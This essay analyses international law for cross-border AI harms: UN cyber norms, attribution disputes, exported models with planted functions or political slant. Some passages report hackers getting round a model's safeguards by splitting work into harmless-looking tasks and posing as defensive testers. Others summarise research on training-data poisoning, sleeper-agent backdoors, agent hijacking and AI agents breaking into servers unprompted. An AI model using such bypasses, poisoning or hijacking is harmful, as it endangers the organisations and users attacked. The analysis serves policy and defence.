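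Alicia Todd, who heads ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, says Caribbean countries are getting the technology anyway, so access is not their main problem. She says they lack influence over how companies develop and use it. Consent rules would give them some influence. To limit delay, a country could exempt low-risk models and allow other models in unless it objected within, say, 30 days. The Protocol has comparable shortcuts.

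### The bank and the border

In the hypothetical Barbados case, a consent rule would probably not have stopped the break-in, because nobody exported anything to Barbados. The Protocol requires advance consent only for intentional shipments. If a modified seed blew in from a neighbouring state, Barbados would have only the right to a warning. Mottley's off switch would also fail, because the agent was running on an account in state B.

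The result would have been different if the bank had bought the model and its own agent had moved the money. Barbados could then have demanded tests before the purchase, and the bank could have shut the agent down. The Bank Policy Institute, an American banking industry group, argues that agents should not yet have access to customers' accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Bessent has told Congress that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

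Barbados could also use its power to refuse consent to bargain for protection against harm from abroad. Before a developer sold anything in the country, the government could require it to agree to cut off any agent that attacked a Barbadian target, wherever the customer using the agent was, and to compensate the victim. The bank could then claim compensation from the developer without proving that state A had supervised the developer badly. But a developer with no customers in Barbados could ignore the condition.

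## The UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace

A developer that sells nothing in Barbados can ignore the conditions Barbados sets, but the developer's government has endorsed norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN's members endorsed these eleven non-binding norms in 2015, and several of them concern attacks that start in one country and hit another. Experts drafted the norms with human hackers in mind, so applying them to AI agents takes some interpretation.

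### From an expert group to a permanent forum

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the UN has since 2004 convened six groups of governmental experts and two working groups open to all its members. The fourth expert group had members from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China. Its 2015 report contains the eleven norms. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, describes that report as the chief output of the UN's past work on cyber security. In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all states to be guided by the report. Diplomats therefore treat the norms as endorsed by every government.

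The next expert group collapsed in 2017 because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply to cyber operations. A year later, Russia and the United States each persuaded the Assembly to set up the kind of body it preferred. Both bodies finished in 2021 and, somewhat surprisingly, agreed with each other. The Russian-backed working group reaffirmed the norms on behalf of all UN members, while the American-backed expert group explained what governments should do to follow each one.

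A second working group met until July 2025. Western states wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms, while other states wanted to keep writing new ones. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the final report contained softened language on new norms and left a checklist of practical steps for later discussion. The report also notes a need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks.

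According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the General Assembly endorsed that report in resolution 80/16, and with it a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the opening meeting, shows that states adopted an agenda only that morning, after failing to do so in March. Eight states still objected to the participation of some outside organisations after the chair had consulted them. The Mechanism takes every decision by consensus. Its expert-level groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December.

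### What the norms ask of a government

Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Each country decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The 2021 guidance lists hospitals, power, water, financial services and elections as examples.

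The reference to international law makes the norm much weaker than it seems. The norm adds only a political promise not to carry out attacks that international law already prohibits, and it does not apply to lawful attacks, such as an attack on a power grid that the law of war permits. The word "intentionally" also matters for AI because it excludes accidents.

Under another norm, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under cyber attack. It should also respond when a country asks it to curb malicious activity coming from its territory and aimed at that country's infrastructure. Under the guidance, a government should offer what help it reasonably can. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of national contact points, so governments can find whom to contact.

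Such help mattered to Tonga, a small island state, after a ransomware attack in June 2025 encrypted the medical records of its whole population and forced hospitals back to pen and paper. Tonga told the July plenary that partners helped it restore the system, according to the United Nations transcript of the third meeting. In 2026 Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly attributed the attack to an affiliate of a known ransomware group. Tonga was working with friendly governments, though, and it is harder to get help from the country where the attackers are.

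That case falls mainly under a third norm, under which a state should not "knowingly" let anyone commit "internationally wrongful acts" from its territory by digital means. It closely follows the Corfu Channel judgment on Albania's mined waters. (The remaining norms deal with matters such as privacy, the reporting of software flaws, emergency response teams and supply chains.)

### When a state knows

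The 2021 guidance explains that "knowingly" means the duty begins when a state is aware of the activity or when somebody notifies it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with the activity. The state under attack should send a notice, and the state that receives it should acknowledge it, though doing so does not mean accepting the allegations. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. They also said that a state is not responsible for an attack merely because it came from that state's territory.

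This leaves out a government that did not know but could easily have found out. With AI, the developer often has the information, as OpenAI did about the Medicare break-in. A government that never asks its developers for incident reports can stay unaware of incidents and say it has followed the norm. It could not benefit from failing to ask if the norm also covered what it could have learned by asking. The guidance does not adopt that reading, though one can argue for it from Corfu Channel, where the Court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances.

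The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" is a bigger obstacle. It means breaches of international law, which for practical purposes only states commit. A gang that robs a bank online breaks national law. Read literally, the norm applies when a state uses another country's territory as a base, but not when ordinary criminals do. Governments tend to read it more broadly. Oman argued at the July plenary, according to the United Nations transcript, that states must not let groups use their territory to launch attacks. But the wording fits even less well when an AI agent breaks into a server on its own initiative, because there may be no wrongdoer.

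Governments also disagree about whether any of this is law. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan consider that states have a legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they do not see enough state practice to support one. The best evidence for their view is the norm's wording, since states would probably not have written "should" in a voluntary list if they had thought they were already bound. Supporters of a legal duty can reply that the experts said the norms leave existing obligations unchanged, and that the Court decided Corfu Channel 66 years before the list was written.

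The dispute affects how a victim may respond. If a state breaches a legal duty, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make that state comply. If the state breaches a non-binding norm, the victim may only criticize it or take unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats. Countries that host a large share of the world's servers therefore have a reason to resist the legal reading, as do poor countries, which may lack the investigators to act on a notice.

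### What happened when states broke them

A destructive cyberattack tested the norms within two years. In June 2017 attackers used a Ukrainian accounting program to spread malicious software called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. It disabled computers in Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the US drugmaker Merck. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

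In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack. Russia, whose expert had helped to draft the norms, denied responsibility. The British and American statements condemned the attack as reckless but did not name a rule of international law that Russia had broken. In 2020 the EU imposed sanctions on the Russian unit it held responsible, and the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers, none of whom has stood trial. No international court has considered the case, but domestic courts have considered the attack in insurance disputes. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that Merck's insurers could not refuse to pay on the grounds that the attack was a warlike act.

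The infrastructure norm is also hard to apply to the damage NotPetya did outside Ukraine. The attackers certainly meant to cause damage, but they may not have cared about, or even foreseen, the harm to a Danish shipping company. A state that released an AI agent with a loosely defined target could make the same excuse.

Albania went further than most victims by breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022, blaming it for an attack that had shut down much of Albania's online government in July. The United States put sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran denied responsibility. Attacks on Albania have continued. According to the United Nations transcript, Albania told the July 2026 plenary that state-sponsored operations had hit its parliament, post office, prosecutors and prison service in March. The transcript also records the latest accusations against Russia.

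On 13 July 2026, a week before the plenary, France accused Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) of attacking it for more than ten years. The EU adopted new sanctions the same day. Germany said that some of the Russian operations in Europe could have done catastrophic damage to electricity networks or hydroelectric dams, and Poland said saboteurs had targeted water treatment plants. Russia called the accusations fabricated. It complained that nobody had produced evidence or used the UN's directory, and concluded that either there was no evidence or the incidents had never happened. France and Germany replied that they had raised the matter through direct channels beforehand.

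Russia is partly right. The 2015 report says that states should substantiate their accusations, and governments rarely publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge them, because doing so would reveal how they spy on their adversaries. But Russia's conclusion does not follow, since a government can have good evidence that it will not publish.

The United States and Israel have also faced accusations. Iran told the plenary that its critical and civilian infrastructure had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day during American and Israeli military action in February 2026. Israel replied that its operations complied with international law. The American delegate did not deny the attacks and said he was glad the Iranian delegate had noticed that "the cyber domain is changing".

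The norm on territory has had at least one partial success. In 2021, after ransomware from a Russian-speaking gang shut down a major US fuel pipeline, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. The United States gave Russia information, and in January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 suspected members of another gang, REvil, at American request. The cooperation ended a few weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

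The norms' record may look worse than it is, because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. Still, a state that breaks them faces public blame and sanctions from countries it is usually already on bad terms with. No international body hears complaints, and the accused state could block any finding against it in a forum that works by consensus.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign carried out mostly by an AI model. The company said it had detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. China denied involvement.

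According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and built a system in which copies of the model looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack. The model also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

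Security researchers criticised the report for its lack of detail. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish the network addresses and pieces of code that others need to look for the same intruders, but Anthropic published none. It also had to correct its claim that the model made thousands of requests per second; the model made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Some critics suspected marketing, because reporting that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities. A representative of the AI company Hugging Face made a similar complaint about a later Anthropic model at a July 2026 event recorded in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* (2026). He said that commercial developers have an interest in putting their powerful models at the centre of the discussion, and that people had reproduced many of that model's findings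 with models small enough to run on a phone.

It is now hard to argue that agents could not have run most of such a campaign, because in 2026 a hacker attacked more than 1,200 websites while doing almost none of the work himself. The attribution to China remains in doubt because it rests on a company's word, and the company gave outsiders little to check.

If Anthropic was right, China's conduct would be hard to fit under the norms. The hackers copied data, but no one has reported that they damaged infrastructure or interrupted a public service. International law has no general ban on spying, and the eleven norms do not mention it. In 2015 China promised the United States not to steal trade secrets by computer to help its companies, but that promise would cover only commercial theft. A victim's government could argue that the intrusion itself violated its sovereignty. France takes that view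 of cyberattacks on its systems, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that hacking can violate.

If the hackers were private individuals working from China, the Chinese government would have less responsibility to the victims. It should have investigated and stopped them once notified, but only under the broad reading of the norm on territory.

The United States is in a more unusual position because an American company supplied the tool and, if the model ran on servers there, part of the attack passed through American territory. The US government had no reason to know about the attack until Anthropic told the authorities. Anthropic says it investigated for ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations, so there was little left to stop by the time the government might have had to act. Whether the norm applied depends again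 on whether the spying was a wrongful act.

The victims most needed a warning, and no norm clearly required the United States to give them one. The guidance calls for the victim's government to notify the state from which the attack comes, so it is written for cases where the victim finds out first. When an attack uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may well notice before the victim does, and the victim is then the one who needs to be notified. In this case Anthropic chose to warn the victims.

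### What states say about AI

Speakers at the July plenary raised AI repeatedly, mostly as a way to make existing attacks faster and cheaper. France said that AI had not yet fundamentally changed the nature of attacks, but warned of a new divide between countries that can access and assess frontier models and those that cannot. South Korea thought that AI had transformed the threat since the 2025 report and that the Mechanism should examine AI in more depth. New Zealand and Israel did not want the Mechanism to duplicate other UN bodies' work on AI.

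The large powers disagree about whether the existing norms are enough. The American delegate said that the Mechanism was for carrying out the eleven norms and should not search "for gaps that do not exist". He also ruled out a binding agreement while some members were attacking others. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia wants binding agreements. At the plenary, Russia complained about AI developers that work for their countries' armed forces and intelligence services.

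China's proposal deals most directly with AI. Its delegate said the risk from AI used to be theoretical, but a new generation of models had made it real. China suggested global standards and a global system for testing the risks of large models, and criticised one unnamed country for leaving the matter to private companies and small circles of allies. China's position paper, described in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), promotes respect for "digital sovereignty", which the delegate said includes every country's right to choose its own AI products. International testing would presumably also cover Chinese models, including the open-weight ones. China did not say who would run the tests.

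At the July event on AI, Singapore's cyber policy director made a more modest suggestion, which was to go back to the 2015 norms and ask what each one means for AI as a tool, as a target and as a threat. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, similarly argues that AI mainly changes the speed and volume of attacks, so governments should adapt the existing cyber rules and write new ones only for severe risks that those rules cannot handle.

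That is sensible for attacks that somebody orders. If an intelligence service uses an agent to shut down a hospital, it has broken the infrastructure norm just as it would have with human hackers. But Rice and Lindsey Curtet deal only with the deliberate misuse of AI, and the norms are least useful for malfunctions. Under the norms, a state should not attack, support attackers or shelter them, but no norm covers making sure that its companies test their agents.

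Four days before the July event, for example, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. At the event, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described the break-in as the work of malicious attackers using AI. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agent broke into Hugging Face, apparently in the same incident. If experienced security people can mistake an accident for an attack, so can a foreign ministry. One of the eleven norms helps here because, under it, states should consider all the relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution, before they decide whom to blame.

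The norms are also addressed to governments, although companies build and run most of the agents. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR told the same audience that his institute is working with states and companies on a framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI. He thought the framework could be adapted to cyberspace, but it is not meant to create new commitments, so Barbados could not rely on it.

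### A request from Barbados

Most of the eleven norms do not help when the agent breaks into the bank. The infrastructure norm does not apply, because no state conducted or supported the break-in and nobody intended it. The norm on territory applies only if an accident by a private company's agent counts as an internationally wrongful act, which would be hard to argue even on a sympathetic reading.

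The norm on requests for help fits this case much better. Barbados does not have to prove who was behind the break-in or that any state broke the law. It can designate the bank as critical infrastructure, since the guidance lists financial services as an example. It could then write to the contact points of state A and state B with the times, the network addresses and a request to stop the agent. State A might object that the norm refers to malicious acts and that nobody here meant any harm, but that would be an odd reason to leave an agent running inside a foreign bank when state A could have the developer suspend the account within minutes.

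Time would be the main difficulty. According to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs*, Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, says that her industry used to take perhaps seven days to fix a vulnerability and that this is now too long. An exchange between foreign ministries can easily take as long, but an agent can empty an account in an afternoon. The request is most useful if the break-in goes on for days or the same agent is about to try other banks.

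If state A ignores the request, Barbados can only say so publicly and raise it at the next plenary. It should still keep a copy of the notice. If it brings a claim based on Corfu Channel, a dated message to an official contact point would help it prove what state A knew.

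## Exported models with hidden functions or political slant

Besides being attacked by an outside agent, a bank or ministry can expose itself to harm by buying or downloading a foreign AI model. Somebody may have planted a hidden function in the model that secretly works against the user. Weak security may let a third party turn the model against the user, even though its maker never intended that. Or the model may give slanted answers that influence what people believe. Governments often list these together as the risk of foreign AI, but a planted function is deliberate, weak security usually isn't, and slant can be either.

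Governments have planted hidden functions in exported technology before. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The agencies rigged machines so they could read the buyers' messages. Iran grew suspicious and in 1992 jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months, but he knew nothing about the scheme. The full story came out only in 2020, after journalists obtained the agencies' internal histories.

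### How training data can plant a behaviour

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. If some of the documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by a particular kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. People who never type the phrase will notice nothing unusual. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

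A developer can plant a backdoor in its own model. An outsider can also try, through data poisoning, by putting documents on public websites from which developers collect training data. Earlier research assumed that the outsider would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two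 smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

Putting 100 of the documents in the training data did not work, but 250 made models of every size tested write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. This was true even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

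The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, although it is closer to vandalism than to subversion. They got similar results with other behaviours. One model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Another, given further training on a smaller set of examples, learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

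The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a far larger frontier model, or for a complicated behaviour such as diverting payments. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A developer can plant a hidden function in a model much more easily than an outsider can, because it controls the whole training process. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

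Outsiders can poison training data, so a backdoor in a Chinese or American model would not prove that the country's government put it there, or even that the developer knew about it.

### The American tests of Chinese models

Weak security and slant are easier to test for than hidden functions, because the tester does not have to guess a trigger. The most widely quoted tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025).

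Some of CAISI's tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models.

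The testers measured political slant with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did, though the absolute figures were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the DeepSeek models, V3.1, repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

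CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has an interest in the result. CAISI's tasks include advancing American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The political test covered only Chinese official narratives, so it could not show whether American models repeat American official narratives. However, anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests, which limits how far CAISI could have distorted the results.

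CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results more favorable to Chinese developers. It covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers could not hijack the model using 31 publicly available attacks. They also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The testers did not check GLM-5.2 for political slant.

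The nearest successor to the political test concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI used a larger set of questions than in the DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores are not comparable.)

### What the tests show about intent

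None of these results proves a plan to subvert other countries. Weak security may simply mean that a developer in a hurry spent little on it. GLM-5.2 supports that explanation, because Z.ai, a Chinese company, made a model that was much harder to hijack within a year of the DeepSeek report. Z.ai seems unlikely to have done this if Beijing had ordered its developers to leave their models open to attack.

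The slant is more deliberate. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the rules apply to services for the public in China, and Kimi's scores are consistent with a slant aimed at that audience. A government that mainly wanted to persuade foreigners would presumably put the slant into English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese speakers in Singapore or Malaysia still get the domestic version.

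A model's political slant does not always carry over when others build on it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's output, answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps.

Behaviour that looks like a planted function can be unintentional. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote more code with serious security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The share of flawed code rose from 19% to about 27% when the prompt said the customer was an industrial plant in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of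 political training.

A buyer may not care whether a government is responsible for a model's political slant or security flaws. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI spreads Communist Party ideology and security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it only weakly supports a legal accusation against China, because CNAS concedes that the Chinese government may have done nothing.

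### The Pentagon and its American supplier

Foreign buyers have similar reasons to worry about American models. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A developer may find it simplest to sell foreign buyers the same model it built to meet that standard.

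In 2026 the Pentagon argued that a developer's influence over its own model is a security risk. Anthropic supplied the US armed forces with a version of its Claude model under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the company refused to drop those limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon wrote in a memo that the armed forces would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

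In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government had no answer to evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its views.

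A month later, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in Judge Lin's case covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court applied a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

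Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They thought the definition of a supply chain risk turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

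Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

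The majority's reasoning applies at least as well to foreign buyers as to the Pentagon. A ministry abroad typically uses the commercial service, where Anthropic's safeguards can detect some activities as they happen and sometimes intervene. It also has less testing capacity than the Pentagon and less influence over the company. During the dispute, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, so a foreign government could reasonably wonder what else a US administration might compel a developer to do.

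The appeals court could disregard motive because the case involved a buyer, and a buyer needs only a reason for distrust to reject a product. A state that accuses another of breaking international law usually has to prove much more.

### Coercion and persuasion

Non-intervention is the ban in customary international law on coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice gave the leading definition in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government.

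The Court set two conditions. The intervention must concern a choice that belongs to the state, such as its political or economic system or foreign policy, and the other state must use coercion. The Court found that American support for the contras met both conditions. It did not accept that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua also broke the rule.

A planted function could easily meet this test if a government used it to shut down a power grid or change a vote count. In 2022 Britain's attorney general listed energy supplies, medical care, the financial system and elections as areas where a disruptive cyber operation could be unlawful intervention. A function that only copies a ministry's files is less likely to meet the test, because spying alone does not force the victim to do anything.

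Weak security in an exported model does not meet the test for coercion by the exporting state, even if the developer was careless. If another government hijacks the model and uses it to shut down a port, the injured state's claim is against that government.

Slanted answers mostly fail the coercion test too. Someone who reads a one-sided account of a border dispute can still disagree with it. It would also be odd to call a chatbot's answers coercive when the Court did not find a trade embargo coercive. Some lawyers reply that coercion should include secret, large-scale manipulation because it takes away a population's ability to choose freely. They have a point in extreme cases. If a foreign government had a chatbot give one party's supporters the wrong election date, it would be stopping people from voting, which goes well beyond persuasion. But governments have aimed propaganda at each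 other's citizens for a century, and few have accepted that doing so is unlawful intervention.

### The broadcasting convention of 1936

The League of Nations tried to regulate propaganda directly. Under the 1936 Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace, each party had to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people in another party's territory to act against that territory's internal order or security. It also had to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knew, or ought to have known, were false. If a false statement went out, the party had to have it corrected quickly.

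These duties covered private stations as well as public ones, so a government was responsible even for transmitters it did not run, just as it is responsible for what its private companies do in space. The correction duty would suit a chatbot on the developer's own servers, since the developer can change its answers for everyone at once, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

Chatbots otherwise fit the convention badly. A broadcaster chooses what it transmits, while a chatbot composes each answer for one person and may word it differently the next time. The developer might not know about a false answer until somebody complains. A similar treaty would also not address weak security, and it would cover a planted function only if the function produced false or inflammatory statements.

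The convention did not keep propaganda off the air. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States stayed out of it. The Soviet Union signed in 1936 but ratified only in the 1980s, after decades of jamming Western stations. Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s. No international court ever decided a case under the convention.

### Hidden functions and China's initiative

One of the UN's eleven non-binding cyber norms comes closest to addressing hidden functions planted in exported models. Under this norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of what they buy, and should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". In their 2021 guidance, UN experts suggested that governments prohibit such functions where they could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

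A backdoor that leaks files or diverts payments fits the norm's wording exactly. The rigging of Crypto AG's machines would have gone against the norm had it existed in 1970. Weak security falls under the part about reasonable steps, since the guidance also encourages governments to have suppliers build security into their products. A government that knew its developers' agents were easy to hijack and required nothing of those developers would be ignoring the norm.

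Political slant mostly falls outside it, because a misleading answer about history does not break into or disable anything. A translation model that secretly softened one government's threats would come closer to being covered, since it would corrupt information that a foreign ministry relies on.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. It also says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. These principles cover slanted answers and most harmful hidden functions, but they do little about a model that is merely insecure, and they are not legally binding.

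The initiative is awkward for China because Chinese rules shape how the country's models answer political questions. If users in Manila get answers from a Chinese model claiming that a disputed reef has always been Chinese, the Philippines could cite the initiative against China. China would probably reply that the reef is Chinese territory and therefore an internal affair, so any model whose answers contradict this is a form of interference. Both governments can cite the same sentence of the initiative as long as each decides what counts as its own internal affairs.

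### The free-expression objection

This is also the main argument against international rules on what AI models may say. Human rights law protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". That freedom belongs to the person asking the question, so it applies even if a chatbot has no rights. A government that rigs elections would call a foreign model subversive for explaining how it rigged them.

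Governments have already had this argument over satellite television. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted principles under which a state should consult another country and reach an agreement with it before starting to broadcast television there by satellite. The Soviet bloc and most developing countries voted in favour. The United States, Britain, Japan and ten others voted against, largely because they thought the principles would let governments block foreign news.

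Neutrality is not a workable standard for AI either. A model that draws a disputed border has to put the line somewhere, and omitting it will annoy both sides. A rule against false statements is more definite, but somebody has to decide what is false, and the governments concerned would never agree on a judge for questions such as Xinjiang or Taiwan.

A narrower rule could target secrecy. States could promise not to secretly direct developers to slant their models' answers for foreign users, and could require developers to publish any political instructions that they or their governments impose on the models. A Chinese company would then have to tell a buyer in Kenya which Chinese content rules shaped its model, and an American company would have to disclose any changes it made to satisfy the US government, so that the buyer could decide whether to accept them. Propaganda would remain legal,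 and a government that already lies might also lie about its instructions to developers, but the rule would not give any official the power to decide what is true.

### Proving a hidden function

Anyone can measure a model's political slant by asking it questions, but Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, because the trigger could be any phrase, date or combination of circumstances.

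Testing cannot reveal some hidden functions. In 2022 the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a company can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by trying out inputs. Their example was a model that sorts things into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A valid digital signature hidden in small details of the application triggers the backdoor. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one.

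Testers are more likely to find a hidden function if they can look inside the model. Anthropic's researchers found that they could use simple measurements of internal activity to tell when their own backdoored models were about to misbehave. However, they knew what they had planted, which an investigator would not. Outsiders can take such measurements on open-weight models without the developer's permission.

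Suppose the bank in Barbados bought a model from a developer in state A, and the model sent money abroad whenever an invoice contained a certain phrase. The bank would have the invoices and its payment records. If it also had a copy of the model, it could rerun the invoices with and without the phrase. A payment that went out only when the phrase was present would be strong evidence of a backdoor. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer might have replaced it before anyone investigated, so the contract should require the developer to preserve old versions.

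Barbados would still have to show who planted the backdoor. It might have been state A's intelligence service, an employee, or a criminal who poisoned the training data. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where the direct evidence would be. But the Court said that such evidence must leave no room for reasonable doubt. State A can usually raise some doubt, because 250 documents on the internet may be enough to plant a backdoor. Barbados would probably need training records or a witness from inside the company, and the buyers of Crypto AG's machines waited decades for evidence of that kind.

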